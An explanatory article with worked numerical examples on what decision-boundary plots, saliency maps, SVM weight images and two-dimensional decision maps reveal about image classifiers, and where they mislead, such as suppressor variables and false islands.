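# What decision-boundary plots and saliency maps reveal about image classifiers

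## What a decision boundary is and what a saliency map claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. A network can have many millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why one chest X-ray was labelled "pneumonia" and another was not, so researchers draw pictures of what the classifier does. A decision-boundary plot shows where, among all possible images, the label changes. A saliency map shows how important each pixel or region of a single image is to its label, as a number. Both start from the scores the classifier computes for each possible label.

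### From pixels to scores

A digital image is a list of brightness values, one per pixel in a greyscale picture and three per pixel in a colour one. The lecture slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) use colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. If each number is a coordinate, the picture is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly identical pictures lie close together, and changing any pixel moves the point.

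The classifier turns these coordinates into one score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The Stanford slides write this as f = Wx + b, where x holds the 3,072 pixel values, W has one row of weights for each of ten classes, and b holds ten constants. A neural network computes its scores in more steps but also produces one per class. Most networks then convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This doesn't change which class ranks highest, so *IPGuard* (2019), which describes a way to recognise stolen copies of a network by its boundary, uses either the largest score or the largest probability to pick the label.

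Since nobody can picture 3,072 dimensions, take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two classes, A and B, with these scores:

score of A = 3x₁ + x₂

score of B = x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5

For the image (0.8, 0.3), a bright pixel beside a dark one, A scores 2.7 and B scores 1.9. Softmax turns that into 69% and 31%. Only the difference between the scores decides the label, and here it is

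d = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 = 0.8.

A wins wherever d is positive and B wherever it is negative.

### The boundary and the way to it

The decision boundary is the set of images at which the two highest class scores are equal. In the example it is the straight line d = 0, which crosses the square of possible images. With more than two classes, the tie must be between the two highest scores, because a tie between losing classes doesn't affect the label. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) includes this condition in its definition. The boundary always has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so for the Stanford images it is a surface of 3,071 dimensions.

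A decision boundary separates decision regions, which are connected sets of images that all receive the same class. A linear classifier gives each class at most one region, but a neural network could in principle split a class into many. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, use "region" more loosely, for all images with one label. In the network they examined, they could join every pair of same-label images they tried by a continuous path that stayed within the class, which suggests that each class forms a single connected region.

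Finding the quickest way across the boundary requires the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each pixel changes slightly. The gradient of d is (2, −1). Brightening pixel 1 slightly raises d by twice the change in brightness, and brightening pixel 2 lowers d by the change in brightness. Of all steps of a given length, a step along the gradient changes d the most, while a step at right angles to it leaves d unchanged. The score difference d stays at zero along the boundary, so its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues state the same property for neural networks, at each point of the boundary between two classes.

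The shortest way out of A's region is therefore to move against the gradient, darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 2 by half as much. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the distance for a linear score as the size of d divided by the length of the gradient. Here the gradient's length is √(2² + 1²) = √5, so the distance is 0.8/√5, or about 0.36, and the nearest boundary point is (0.48, 0.46). At that point d is 0.96 − 0.46 − 0.5 = 0, which confirms that it lies on the boundary.

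The calculation needs the slopes of the difference between the two scores. The slopes of A's score alone are (3, 1), so brightening the second pixel raises A's score, but it raises B's score twice as fast and moves the image towards B. Many saliency maps use the slopes of a single class score, so they can mark a pixel as support for a class when brightening that pixel would help a rival class more.

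When there are several rival classes, the one with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. The DeepFool formula divides each rival's score gap by the length of that gap's gradient and picks the smallest result. Suppose a third class C trails A by 1.0 at our image, and the difference between A and C has slopes of 3 and 4. C is further behind than B, but the tie with C is only 1.0/5 = 0.20 away.

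This is why it helps to keep two quantities apart that both go by the name of margin. An image's margin is how far its score lies from the point where the decision would change, which is 0.8 in the example. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, call this the logit margin and reserve the plain word for the distance in the space of images, 0.36 here. They warn that a larger logit margin does not have to mean a larger distance. The example bears them out: if both scores were ten times as large, d would be 8 and softmax would give A more than 99.9%, but the line d = 0 would not have moved, and the image would still be 0.36 away from it. (For support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, "margin" also means the gap between the classes that training maximises.)

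In a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, so the gradient at the image may point in a different direction from the gradient at the nearest boundary point. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the step that would reach the boundary if it were linear, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the label changes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object that the result may be on or past the boundary without being the nearest boundary point. The shortest step must be parallel to the gradient at the point where it lands, and DeepFool does not enforce this. Their own method alternates DeepFool's steps with a correction that turns the path towards the required direction. Saliency maps built on the gradient at the image itself therefore show the direction to the boundary only approximately, and do so best when the boundary is close.

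### Several questions about one image

A decision-boundary plot shows many images as dots, without their pixels. When the image space has thousands of dimensions, the axes of a flat plot generally mix many pixels together. A saliency map shows the pixels of a single image and gives no information about where other images fall. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying calculation as a function that takes a classifier and an image of *n* values and returns *n* importance scores. Each score is called an attribution, and the attributions arranged in the shape of the image form the saliency map.

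Wang and colleagues also explain why there is no single correct map. A map has *n* unknown attributions but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. Which one a researcher computes depends on the question, and at least four are in use.

The slopes measure how sensitive the score is to very small changes in each pixel. For the two-pixel image, the map of these slopes is (2, −1). In a linear classifier, the slopes are the same for every image, so every image gets the same map, including an entirely black one.

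**Which pixels account for the score?** The answer depends on each pixel's actual brightness and on a baseline, a reference input such as a black or blurred image that represents the absence of information. Against a black baseline, pixel 1 contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to d and pixel 2 contributes −0.3. These contributions sum to 1.3, which equals the rise from d = −0.5 on the black image to d = 0.8 on our image. This property is called completeness. It rules out some maps but still allows more than one, since (0.65, 0.65) also sums to 1.3.

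So two reasonable maps of one decision, (2, −1) and (1.6, −0.3), already differ. They rank the pixels in the same order, but two such maps don't always agree on that. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the order flips. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the predicted total and the second contributes $10,000. Both rankings are correct, and readers can't tell from a heatmap without a caption which one it displays.

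Changing the baseline can also reverse the order of the pixels, even when the classifier and the image stay the same. In the two-pixel example, the contributions become −0.4 and 0.7 when measured from a white image instead of a black one. Pixel 1 now counts slightly against A because it is a little darker than white, and the darkness of pixel 2 is now the main evidence for A.

**Which region would change the decision if someone altered it?** With pixel 2 held at 0.3, darkening pixel 1 to 0.4 makes the scores equal, and darkening it further makes B win. Pixel 2 has a slope and a contribution, but changing it alone cannot alter the label, because it would need a brightness of 1.1 and white is 1.

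In a linear classifier, blacking out a pixel lowers d by exactly the pixel's contribution measured from black, so this question is close to the previous one. In a network, the two questions can have different answers. Ancona and colleagues describe how many white pixels may carry the same evidence, so that removing one hardly changes the score but removing a group lowers it. One number per pixel cannot record such a dependence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace the use of heatmaps as explanations to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, though they do not endorse that assumption.

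**Where is the object?** This can't be determined from d, so a person has to look at the picture and outline the object. People nonetheless use saliency maps to locate objects, and often judge the maps by how well they do this.

### Faithfulness, localisation and plausibility

There are three standards for judging a saliency map. Faithfulness is how well the map marks the regions that change the model's output when altered. Localisation is how well the map overlaps the region a person has marked as the object or disease. Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person, whether or not it shows what the model used.

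A map can localise an object well and still be unfaithful to the classifier. Suppose pixel 2 holds the object in our image. A map that lights up pixel 2 and leaves pixel 1 dark would localise the object perfectly, even though blacking out pixel 1 flips the label and blacking out pixel 2 does not. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) presents a method, PACE, that produces this kind of map by design. PACE multiplies the classifier's map by a second signal, which responds to anything unusual in the X-ray and which the classifier never receives. This shifts the result towards abnormal tissue and away from the evidence behind the label. The paper calls the product "a localizer, not an explanation of the model" and refers readers who want to know why the model predicted a finding to a different map.

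The reverse case arises through shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to recognise. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, work with a collection of brain scans in which, as earlier research had shown, the type of tumour is predictable from parts of the scan outside the tumour, partly because of how the slices were selected. A faithful map of a classifier that used those cues would miss the tumour, and its localisation score would be poor because the map was accurate. (In their own experiment, a change to the training improved localisation without a consistent gain in faithfulness.)

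Plausibility guarantees neither of the others. A neat patch over a lung may look right to a layperson but miss the spot a radiologist would outline. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, because people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning. If they understood the reasoning, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

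Their argument is convincing about human judgement, but measuring faithfulness still depends on a choice, because the definition involves altering a region and somebody has to decide how to alter it. In the two-pixel image, replacing pixels with black makes pixel 1 matter more, with a change in d of 1.6 against 0.3 for pixel 2. Replacing them with white makes pixel 2 matter more, with a change of 0.7 against 0.4 for pixel 1. A map that ranks pixel 1 first is therefore faithful if the replacement is black and unfaithful if it is white. Akter and colleagues accordingly treat such measurements as conditional on the procedure. Jacovi and Goldberg would give up the yes-or-no verdict and ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

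## Support vector machines and the image of their weights

The support vector machine (SVM) dates from the early 1990s, before the deep networks behind most current image recognition. In its basic form it is linear and separates two classes, so it has exactly one weight per pixel, and a researcher can display those weights as a picture. This is about the simplest possible saliency map, but people still misread it easily, and they make the same mistake with maps of far more complicated models.

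### The widest gap between two classes

Call the two classes +1 and −1. The SVM computes a single score,

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels. This f does the job of the score difference d in the two-pixel example: its sign gives the class, and the decision boundary is the flat surface f = 0. If one flat surface separates the training images of the two classes, infinitely many others usually do too. Training picks the one in the middle of the widest gap, as far as possible from the nearest images on either side.

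Rescaling w and b together doesn't move the boundary, so by convention the scale is set to make f equal +1 at one edge of the gap and −1 at the other. The width of the gap is then 2 divided by the length of w, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *EasySVM*, so the shortest w that keeps every training image on its own side of the gap gives the widest gap. When classes overlap, as real ones often do, training lets some images fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, with a penalty per violation, C, that the user sets.

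The solution always has the form

w = Σ yᵢ αᵢ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1) and αᵢ is a coefficient that training finds. The coefficient is zero for most images. The images with a coefficient above zero are the support vectors, and when the classes separate cleanly they all lie on the edges of the gap.

*Visualization of Support Vector Machines with Unsupervised Learning* (Hamel, 2006) gives an example with eight points in three dimensions, small enough to solve by hand. The last two columns of the table come from the calculation below it.

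| Points | Class | Score f | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | A (+1) | 5/3 | no |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | A (+1) | 1 | yes |
| (4,0,0), (0,4,0), (0,0,4) | B (−1) | −1 | yes |
| (5,5,5) | B (−1) | −25/3 | no |

The three support vectors of class A lie on the plane x + y + z = 1 and those of class B on x + y + z = 4. The boundary runs halfway between them, at x + y + z = 2.5. Since w is perpendicular to the boundary, it is a multiple of (1,1,1), and f has to fall from 1 to −1 while the sum of the coordinates rises by 3. That gives w = −(2/3)(1,1,1) and b = 5/3. The length of w is 2/√3, so the gap is √3 wide, or about 1.73. The formula for w gives the same result if each support vector has the coefficient 2/9, since the first entry is then 2/9 × 1 − 2/9 × 4 = −2/3. (Hamel prints −2.81 for each entry, a longer vector in the same direction.) Deleting (0,0,0) and (5,5,5) would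 not move the boundary.

### Curved boundaries

Putting the formula for w into the score gives f(x) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b. A new image enters this only through its products with the support vectors, and the product of two images is a rough measure of how similar they are. A kernel SVM replaces it with another measure of similarity, called the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

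which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, faster if γ is large. The score becomes a weighted vote of the support vectors in which the nearby ones count most. The boundary can now curve, or close around a cluster of images.

A Gaussian-kernel SVM has no single weight per pixel. Suppose an image consists of one pixel, mid-grey (0.5) belongs to class +1, and black (0) and white (1) both belong to class −1. No linear classifier can separate these classes, because no single threshold puts grey on one side and both black and white on the other. A Gaussian-kernel SVM with γ = 4 separates them, with all three images as support vectors. Brightening the pixel raises the score of a dark image and lowers that of a light one, so no single weight can describe the pixel's effect on both.

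The local substitute is the gradient. For the Gaussian kernel it is

∇f(x) = 2γ Σ yᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x).

Each term of the gradient is an arrow from the image to a support vector. Arrows to support vectors of class +1 are added and the others are subtracted, and the kernel shrinks arrows to distant support vectors. In the one-pixel example, the slope is about 5.2 at brightness 0.25 and −5.2 at 0.75. It is zero at 0.5, where the score peaks. A gradient map of the mid-grey image would therefore be blank, even though the pixel is the model's only input.

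### Three ways to picture the boundary

Hamel's own display uses a self-organising map, a grid of cells that each hold an artificial data point. For each real data point, the algorithm finds the cell whose artificial point is most similar, then moves the artificial points in that cell and its neighbours part of the way towards the real one. After many rounds, similar data points sit close together on the grid. This process uses neither the class labels nor the SVM. Hamel then marks the support vectors and draws the boundary between them by hand.

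The flat plane appears as a curved line on the map of the eight points, so a curve on such a map is not evidence that the boundary itself curves. Distances on the map are also unreliable. Hamel mapped 38 bone-marrow samples from patients with two types of leukaemia, each described by 7,129 measurements of gene activity. A linear SVM separated the two types perfectly, yet some of its support vectors appeared very far from the drawn boundary. When Hamel retrained the model on only the five measurements with the largest weights, it had fewer support vectors, and most of them appeared close to the drawn boundary.

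Hamel takes a smooth line on the map as a sign that a few features would be enough to tell the classes apart. The five-gene result is consistent with that, but the line is smooth partly because a person drew it. The perfect separation is also weak evidence, because with 38 points in thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary exists for practically any assignment of labels. A later variant removes the need to draw the line by hand by colouring each cell according to the class the SVM assigns to its content. Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer extend the idea to any classifier that outputs a measure of certainty in *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers*.

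Dhar and Cherkassky, in *Visualization and Interpretation of SVM Classifiers*, object that self-organising maps need several settings of their own and don't show the edges of the gap. They propose a simpler method, which is to compute f for every image and draw a histogram of the values, with one colour per class. The boundary is at 0 and the edges of the gap are at +1 and −1. For a linear SVM, this amounts to projecting the data onto w, and for a kernel SVM, f is computed with the kernel formula.

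Dhar and Cherkassky tried this on handwritten 5s and 8s, with 784 pixels per image and 1,000 training images. A Gaussian-kernel SVM separated the training images completely, and many of them clustered at the edges of the gap. The histograms of 1,866 new images overlapped, with 1.23% of the images on the wrong side. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that training penalises images inside the gap, while C and γ are chosen only by the number of errors on a separate set of images. A plot of the training data alone would have made the classes look further apart than they are.

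The histogram can also show that one of a model's two predictions is wrong more often than the other. In *Simple Method for Interpretation of High-Dimensional Nonlinear SVM Classification Models*, Cherkassky and Dhar show a histogram for a model that predicts whether a transplant patient will be alive a year later. The model predicted that 183 patients would be alive and was wrong about 13 of them (7%). It predicted that 118 would be dead and was wrong about 56 (47%). The researchers had weighted a missed death several times as heavily as a false alarm, so this imbalance was to be expected, but a single accuracy figure would not show it.

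The histogram omits everything that doesn't affect the score. In Hamel's example, the points (4,0,0) and (0,4,0) both fall at −1, although they are 5.7 units apart, more than three times the width of the gap. The horizontal axis shows the logit margin, not the distance in image space, and for a kernel SVM no single constant converts one into the other.

A projection tour keeps more of the data's shape by showing a series of flat views from different angles. *Gaining insights into support vector machine pattern classifiers using projection-based tour methods* (Caragea, Cook and Honavar, 2001) applied tours to SVMs. To make the boundary visible, the software scatters sample points over it and projects them along with the data. In Hamel's example, a view that drops the z-coordinate puts (0,0,4), from class B, on top of (0,0,0), from class A, and spreads the sample points across the picture.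 If the viewer turns the data until w lies flat in the picture, the boundary plane appears as a line with one class on each side.

Such an edge-on view shows which variables matter most to the SVM, since the variables whose axes point most steeply across the line have the largest entries in w. Cook, Caragea and Honavar (2004) used tours to explore data on Italian olive oils, which they wanted to assign to regions by their fatty acids, and found ways to simplify the classifiers. This was practical because there were few fatty acids, but with 784 pixels the number of possible views is enormous, and Dhar and Cherkassky consider the burden on the user too heavy.

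### The weights as an image

For a linear SVM on images, a quicker way to get the same information is to arrange the entries of w in the shape of the image. A linear SVM for the 5s and 8s would have 784 weights, which fit the same 28-by-28 frame as the digits. The resulting image is also the model's gradient map. Because w is a weighted sum of support vectors, it resembles a multiple exposure, with the support vectors of one digit added and those of the other subtracted.

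Hamel gives the usual reading of w, that features with larger entries are more important. "Important" could mean that changing the feature has a large effect on the score, or that the feature carries information about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that a feature can have a large effect on the score without carrying information about the class. They write about brain recordings, where a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to find the tissue behind some mental function might cut in the wrong place.

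Their first example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Suppose pixel 1 of an image shows an object and pixel 2 shows a blank wall beside it, both lit by the same flickering lamp. Let s be +1 or −1 depending on the class, and let n be the flicker, random noise with variance 1 that is independent of the class. The pixel values are then x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s and the flicker cancels out. A linear SVM learns the same weights, since all the data lie on the two parallel lines x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1. Both pixels therefore appear equally strong in the weight image, although pixel 2 alone gives no information about the class.

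Haufe and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. Here x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so the result is

(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

They call this the activation pattern. Each entry is proportional to the covariance between one pixel and the model's score, so it measures how much the two rise and fall together across the dataset. Pixel 2's entry is zero because the score no longer contains any flicker.

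The weight map accurately describes how the model responds to its inputs, but it is misleading about where the class information lies. Brightening the wall by one unit lowers the score by one unit, an effect that the pattern (1, 0) does not show.

The irrelevant pixel can even get the larger weight. In a second example, the two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated in a way that makes the best weights proportional to (1, 2). Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and channel 2 alone 0.04, while the weighted combination reaches 0.92. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

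Haufe and colleagues also tested the correction on an 8-by-8 grid, similar to a small image. The class signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger disturbance in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained logistic regression, another linear classifier, on 100 simulated datasets. The weights were consistently large in the upper-right corner across datasets, even though it contained no class signal, so a significance test would have confirmed them. On average, the weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal map. A penalty that keeps weights small raised this to 0.76, and one that sets many weights to zero raised it to 0.65. The patterns produced by the correction had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

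The simulation shows that a model with few non-zero weights can still have them in the wrong places. Haufe and colleagues explain that the weights have to cancel noise as well as pick up signal, and penalizing the number of non-zero weights doesn't separate these two functions.

In this test, the covariance between each pixel and the class label, computed without any classifier, recovered the signal map as accurately as the patterns did. Haufe and colleagues prove that for a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to this covariance. So a pattern largely describes the data, and anyone who wants to know how a changed pixel will affect a particular model's output needs its weights.

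### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like the blank wall a suppressor variable: it has no association with the label but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of explanation methods do with one. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Their setting is a general version of the two-channel example. The noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and the best weights satisfy

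w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂.

The suppressor gets zero weight only if the noise is uncorrelated. Otherwise, the gradient assigns it importance, and so do several methods designed for complex models. These include LIME, which fits a linear model around one image; Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes on the way from a baseline to the image; and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features. The shortest path across the boundary runs along w, so it changes the suppressor too. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because the suppressor can rank first.

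Activation patterns and a few other methods assigned the suppressor exactly zero importance. Wilming and colleagues attributed this to the methods' use of correlations in the data, which the model alone does not contain.

Whether it is a mistake to rate a suppressor as important depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues adopt a tentative definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and most of the methods fail by that standard. But in the lamp example, a classifier that uses only pixel 1 gets about 16% of images wrong, and one that uses both pixels gets none wrong, so a map of what the model uses should mark pixel 2. Wilming and colleagues find that pixel flipping, a faithfulness test that removes features and measures the damage, also rates the suppressor as important. They count this against the test, but the result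 is better described as correct about the model and wrong when a reader applies it to the object or the disease.

People do read maps that way, particularly when they check a model against expert knowledge. Suppose a map of a chest X-ray classifier highlights a patch that the radiologist considers irrelevant. The patch may be a shortcut, like the copyright tag that identified the horse pictures in one well-known photo collection. Or it may be a suppressor that the model uses to subtract the film's overall brightness, which is harmless and even useful. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that such maps cannot straightforwardly confirm or refute that a model is fit for its purpose. The training data can help tell the two apart, since a shortcut predicts the label by itself and a pure suppressor does not. An activation pattern would leave out the suppressor but keep the shortcut.

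The correction is harder to apply to curved boundaries. The covariance between each feature and the model's output is easy to compute for any model, and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, uses it to interpret a kernel method. But covariance captures only linear relationships. Across the black, mid-grey and white images of the one-pixel example, the covariance between brightness and score is zero, so the only pixel would appear irrelevant in the pattern. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) therefore work locally in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input with a linear model, then converts that model's weights into a pattern. They report fewer false-positive attributions than with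 other methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark for explanation methods.

No one knows how often suppressors distort maps of real images. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in various methods on simulated data and says its extent probably differs considerably between applications. The paper recommends simulating realistic data for the application at hand, with the informative features known in advance, and checking which features the chosen method marks.

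## Drawing a high-dimensional boundary in two dimensions

Hamel's self-organising maps of support vector machines needed a person to draw the boundary by hand. Newer methods draw it from the classifier's labels. Each point in the picture stands for one image, and its colour shows the label the classifier gives that image. The difficulty is deciding which image each point stands for. A handwritten digit of 784 pixels has 784 coordinates and a point in the picture has two, so any rule leaves out nearly all possible images. Decision maps use a rule derived from a dataset, and slices use one defined by three chosen real images.

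### How a decision map is made

*Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries* (Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea, 2018) describes the original method. The method starts from a trained classifier and a set of images, usually the training set.

1. Project the images onto a plane. A projection method such as t-SNE or UMAP gives each image a position (u, v) and tries to keep similar images close together.
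2. Build an inverse projection, a function g that takes a position and returns 784 pixel values. It works from the positions in step 1, each paired with its image.
3. Lay a fine grid over the plane and apply g to every grid point. This yields an artificial image for each point, including the points where no real image lies.
4. Run the classifier on each artificial image.
5. Colour each grid point by the predicted class. The boundary appears wherever neighbouring points differ in colour.

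The classifier is not used until step 4, so two classifiers trained on the same data get the same layout, and any difference in colour comes from the classifiers. Rodrigues and colleagues compared three classifiers this way on 2,310 outdoor image samples in seven classes, each described by 19 measurements such as colour and contrast. Logistic regression classified about 89% of the test samples correctly, a support vector machine about 87%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the five most similar training samples, about 95%. Plain scatter plots of the labelled samples looked almost the same for all three. The decision maps showed places where the nearest-neighbour classifier extended one class into an area that the other two classifiers assigned to a different class. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy to these differences. That goes a little far,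 because most points on the map represent artificial samples, and accuracy depends only on the real ones.

The original program classifies several artificial samples per grid point. The point's hue shows the majority class, and its colour is greyer when the samples are classified differently, which marks places near a boundary. For a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s, the map barely changed when Rodrigues and colleagues varied the grid from 50 by 50 to 500 by 500 points and the minimum number of samples per point from 1 to 15.

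The choice of projection matters much more. *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, 2019) tested 28 projections and two inverse projections. The best results came from combining t-SNE or UMAP with a neural network that learns to map points in the plane back to images.

### Why a map has islands

Maps of difficult problems often contain islands, small patches of one colour inside a region of another. The projection can create a false island by putting a single picture in the wrong place. Suppose t-SNE places one sandal among the shirts when projecting the clothing pictures used in the 2019 comparison. The inverse projection then learns to return a sandal at that position, the classifier correctly labels it "sandal", and a sandal-coloured island appears among the shirts. The island is false because no sandal is near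 the shirts in the image space.

An island can also be real, meaning that the classifier does give different labels to very similar images. According to Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, the classifier has then either captured a fine distinction between classes or made a mistake on images that belong to the same class.

All three islands look alike on the map, but a researcher can tell them apart by comparing the original images. If the images in an island are far in image space from those around them on the map, the projection created the island. If they are close, the true labels show whether the classifier was right. Checking islands one by one is tedious, and true labels are unavailable once a classifier is in use, so Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues remove badly projected images before they build the inverse projection. This leaves fewer false islands on the map, but it can also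 remove unusual images that the classifier treats differently.

### Letting labels or the classifier shape the map

In the original method, separate programs handle the projection and its inverse. An image sent to the plane and back can come out noticeably different, which adds ragged edges and islands to the map. *SDBM* (supervised decision boundary maps; Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, 2022) trains one neural network to do both jobs. The network compresses each image to two numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It also learns from the class labels, which draws images of the same class together on the plane.

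For ten classes of clothing and for recordings of human movement, the original maps were so noisy that it was hard to make out any regions. If these maps were accurate, the label would flip at the slightest change in the input. Oliveira and colleagues point out that logistic regression cannot behave like that, because its boundaries cannot bend enough. The noise must therefore have come from the projection, and their own maps of the same classifiers were much smoother.

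A smoother map is not necessarily more accurate, though. On artificial clusters of known shape, the supervised maps had compact regions and almost straight boundaries for logistic regression, as they should. For real datasets, nobody knows the true shape of the regions, and Oliveira and colleagues call this an open problem. Using the labels also has a drawback. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues had called an earlier label-guided projection "possible but risky", because the picture no longer shows the data as they are. Two classes that overlap in the image space can look separated because the network learned to separate them.

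DeepView (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2020) uses the classifier itself to shape the layout. It adapts UMAP so that the distance between two images depends on how differently the classifier responds to them, which leaves more room on the map for the differences that affect its decision. But every classifier gets its own layout, so a reader comparing two maps can't tell whether a region moved because the boundary moved or because the images did.

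Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, compared the three methods on several datasets, and none was best on every measure. They recommend the original method to users who already have a projection they want to keep, and advise against DeepView when speed or smoothness matters.

Oliveira and colleagues found that the original method took about five minutes to compute a map of 300 by 300 points for data with 500 dimensions, while theirs took seven seconds. Much of that gap has since closed, because the original method now usually uses a neural network as its inverse projection. *Computing Fast and Accurate Maps for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Grosu and Telea, 2025) reports about ten seconds for a map of 250 by 250 points with every method except DeepView, which takes several hours.

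Their own technique, FastDBM, is roughly ten times faster because it skips most of the grid. It divides the map into square blocks and classifies only the image at the centre of each. If the neighbouring blocks all have the same label, it fills the whole block with that label's colour. Otherwise it splits the block into four and repeats the procedure. On a map of handwritten digits with 65,536 points, only a handful differed from the full calculation. However, the shortcut can miss regions narrower than a block. In that test the first blocks were 32 points wide, so a small island between their centres could vanish, whether or not it was real.

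*Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) cites an earlier test in which the original and supervised maps were quite robust to small disturbances. The drawing procedure therefore doesn't exaggerate small changes, but the maps could still show the boundary inaccurately.

### A surface inside the image space

Even a perfect inverse projection would miss most of the boundary. Suppose images have three pixels, and all the training images have the same third pixel, 0.5. The projection keeps the first two pixels as map coordinates, and the inverse projection returns

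g(u, v) = (u, v, 0.5).

Suppose the classifier chooses class A whenever x₁ + x₃ is greater than 1. On the map, where x₃ is fixed at 0.5, the boundary is the line u = 0.5. The classifier assigns a new image, (0.3, 0.6, 0.9), to A, since 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. But the image lands at (0.3, 0.6), where the map has the colour of B. That colour is correct for the image the map depicts there, (0.3, 0.6, 0.5), which the classifier assigns to B.

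Wang and Telea observed the same thing with real data. They used three measurements from each of 100 iris flowers of two species, so they could draw the entire data space. They trained six classifiers and used each one to label a grid of 150 by 150 by 150 points to find its true boundary. They then plotted the points that the decision maps represent. Each map covered a curved sheet that passed through the data and crossed the true boundary roughly at right angles. The boundary on a decision map is the curve where this sheet meets the true boundary.

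The curves on the maps showed whether a classifier's boundaries were smooth or jagged, but the maps showed the number of regions less reliably. A decision tree, which splits the data by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, had given one species two separate regions, and only the original method showed both.

Nobody can draw the sheet in more than three dimensions, so Wang and Telea measured it. For each data point, they took the 120 nearest neighbours and counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the neighbours' variation. Points spread over a flat sheet need two directions, while the handwritten digits needed 53 on average. The table gives the average for the same digits after each method projected them to the plane and back, along with the times from Wang, Grosu and Telea.

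| Method | What shapes the layout | Time for 250 × 250 points | Directions needed after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the images | about 10 seconds | 3.85 |
| Supervised (SDBM) | the images and their labels | about 10 seconds | 1.96 |
| DeepView | the images and the classifier | several hours | 6.02 |

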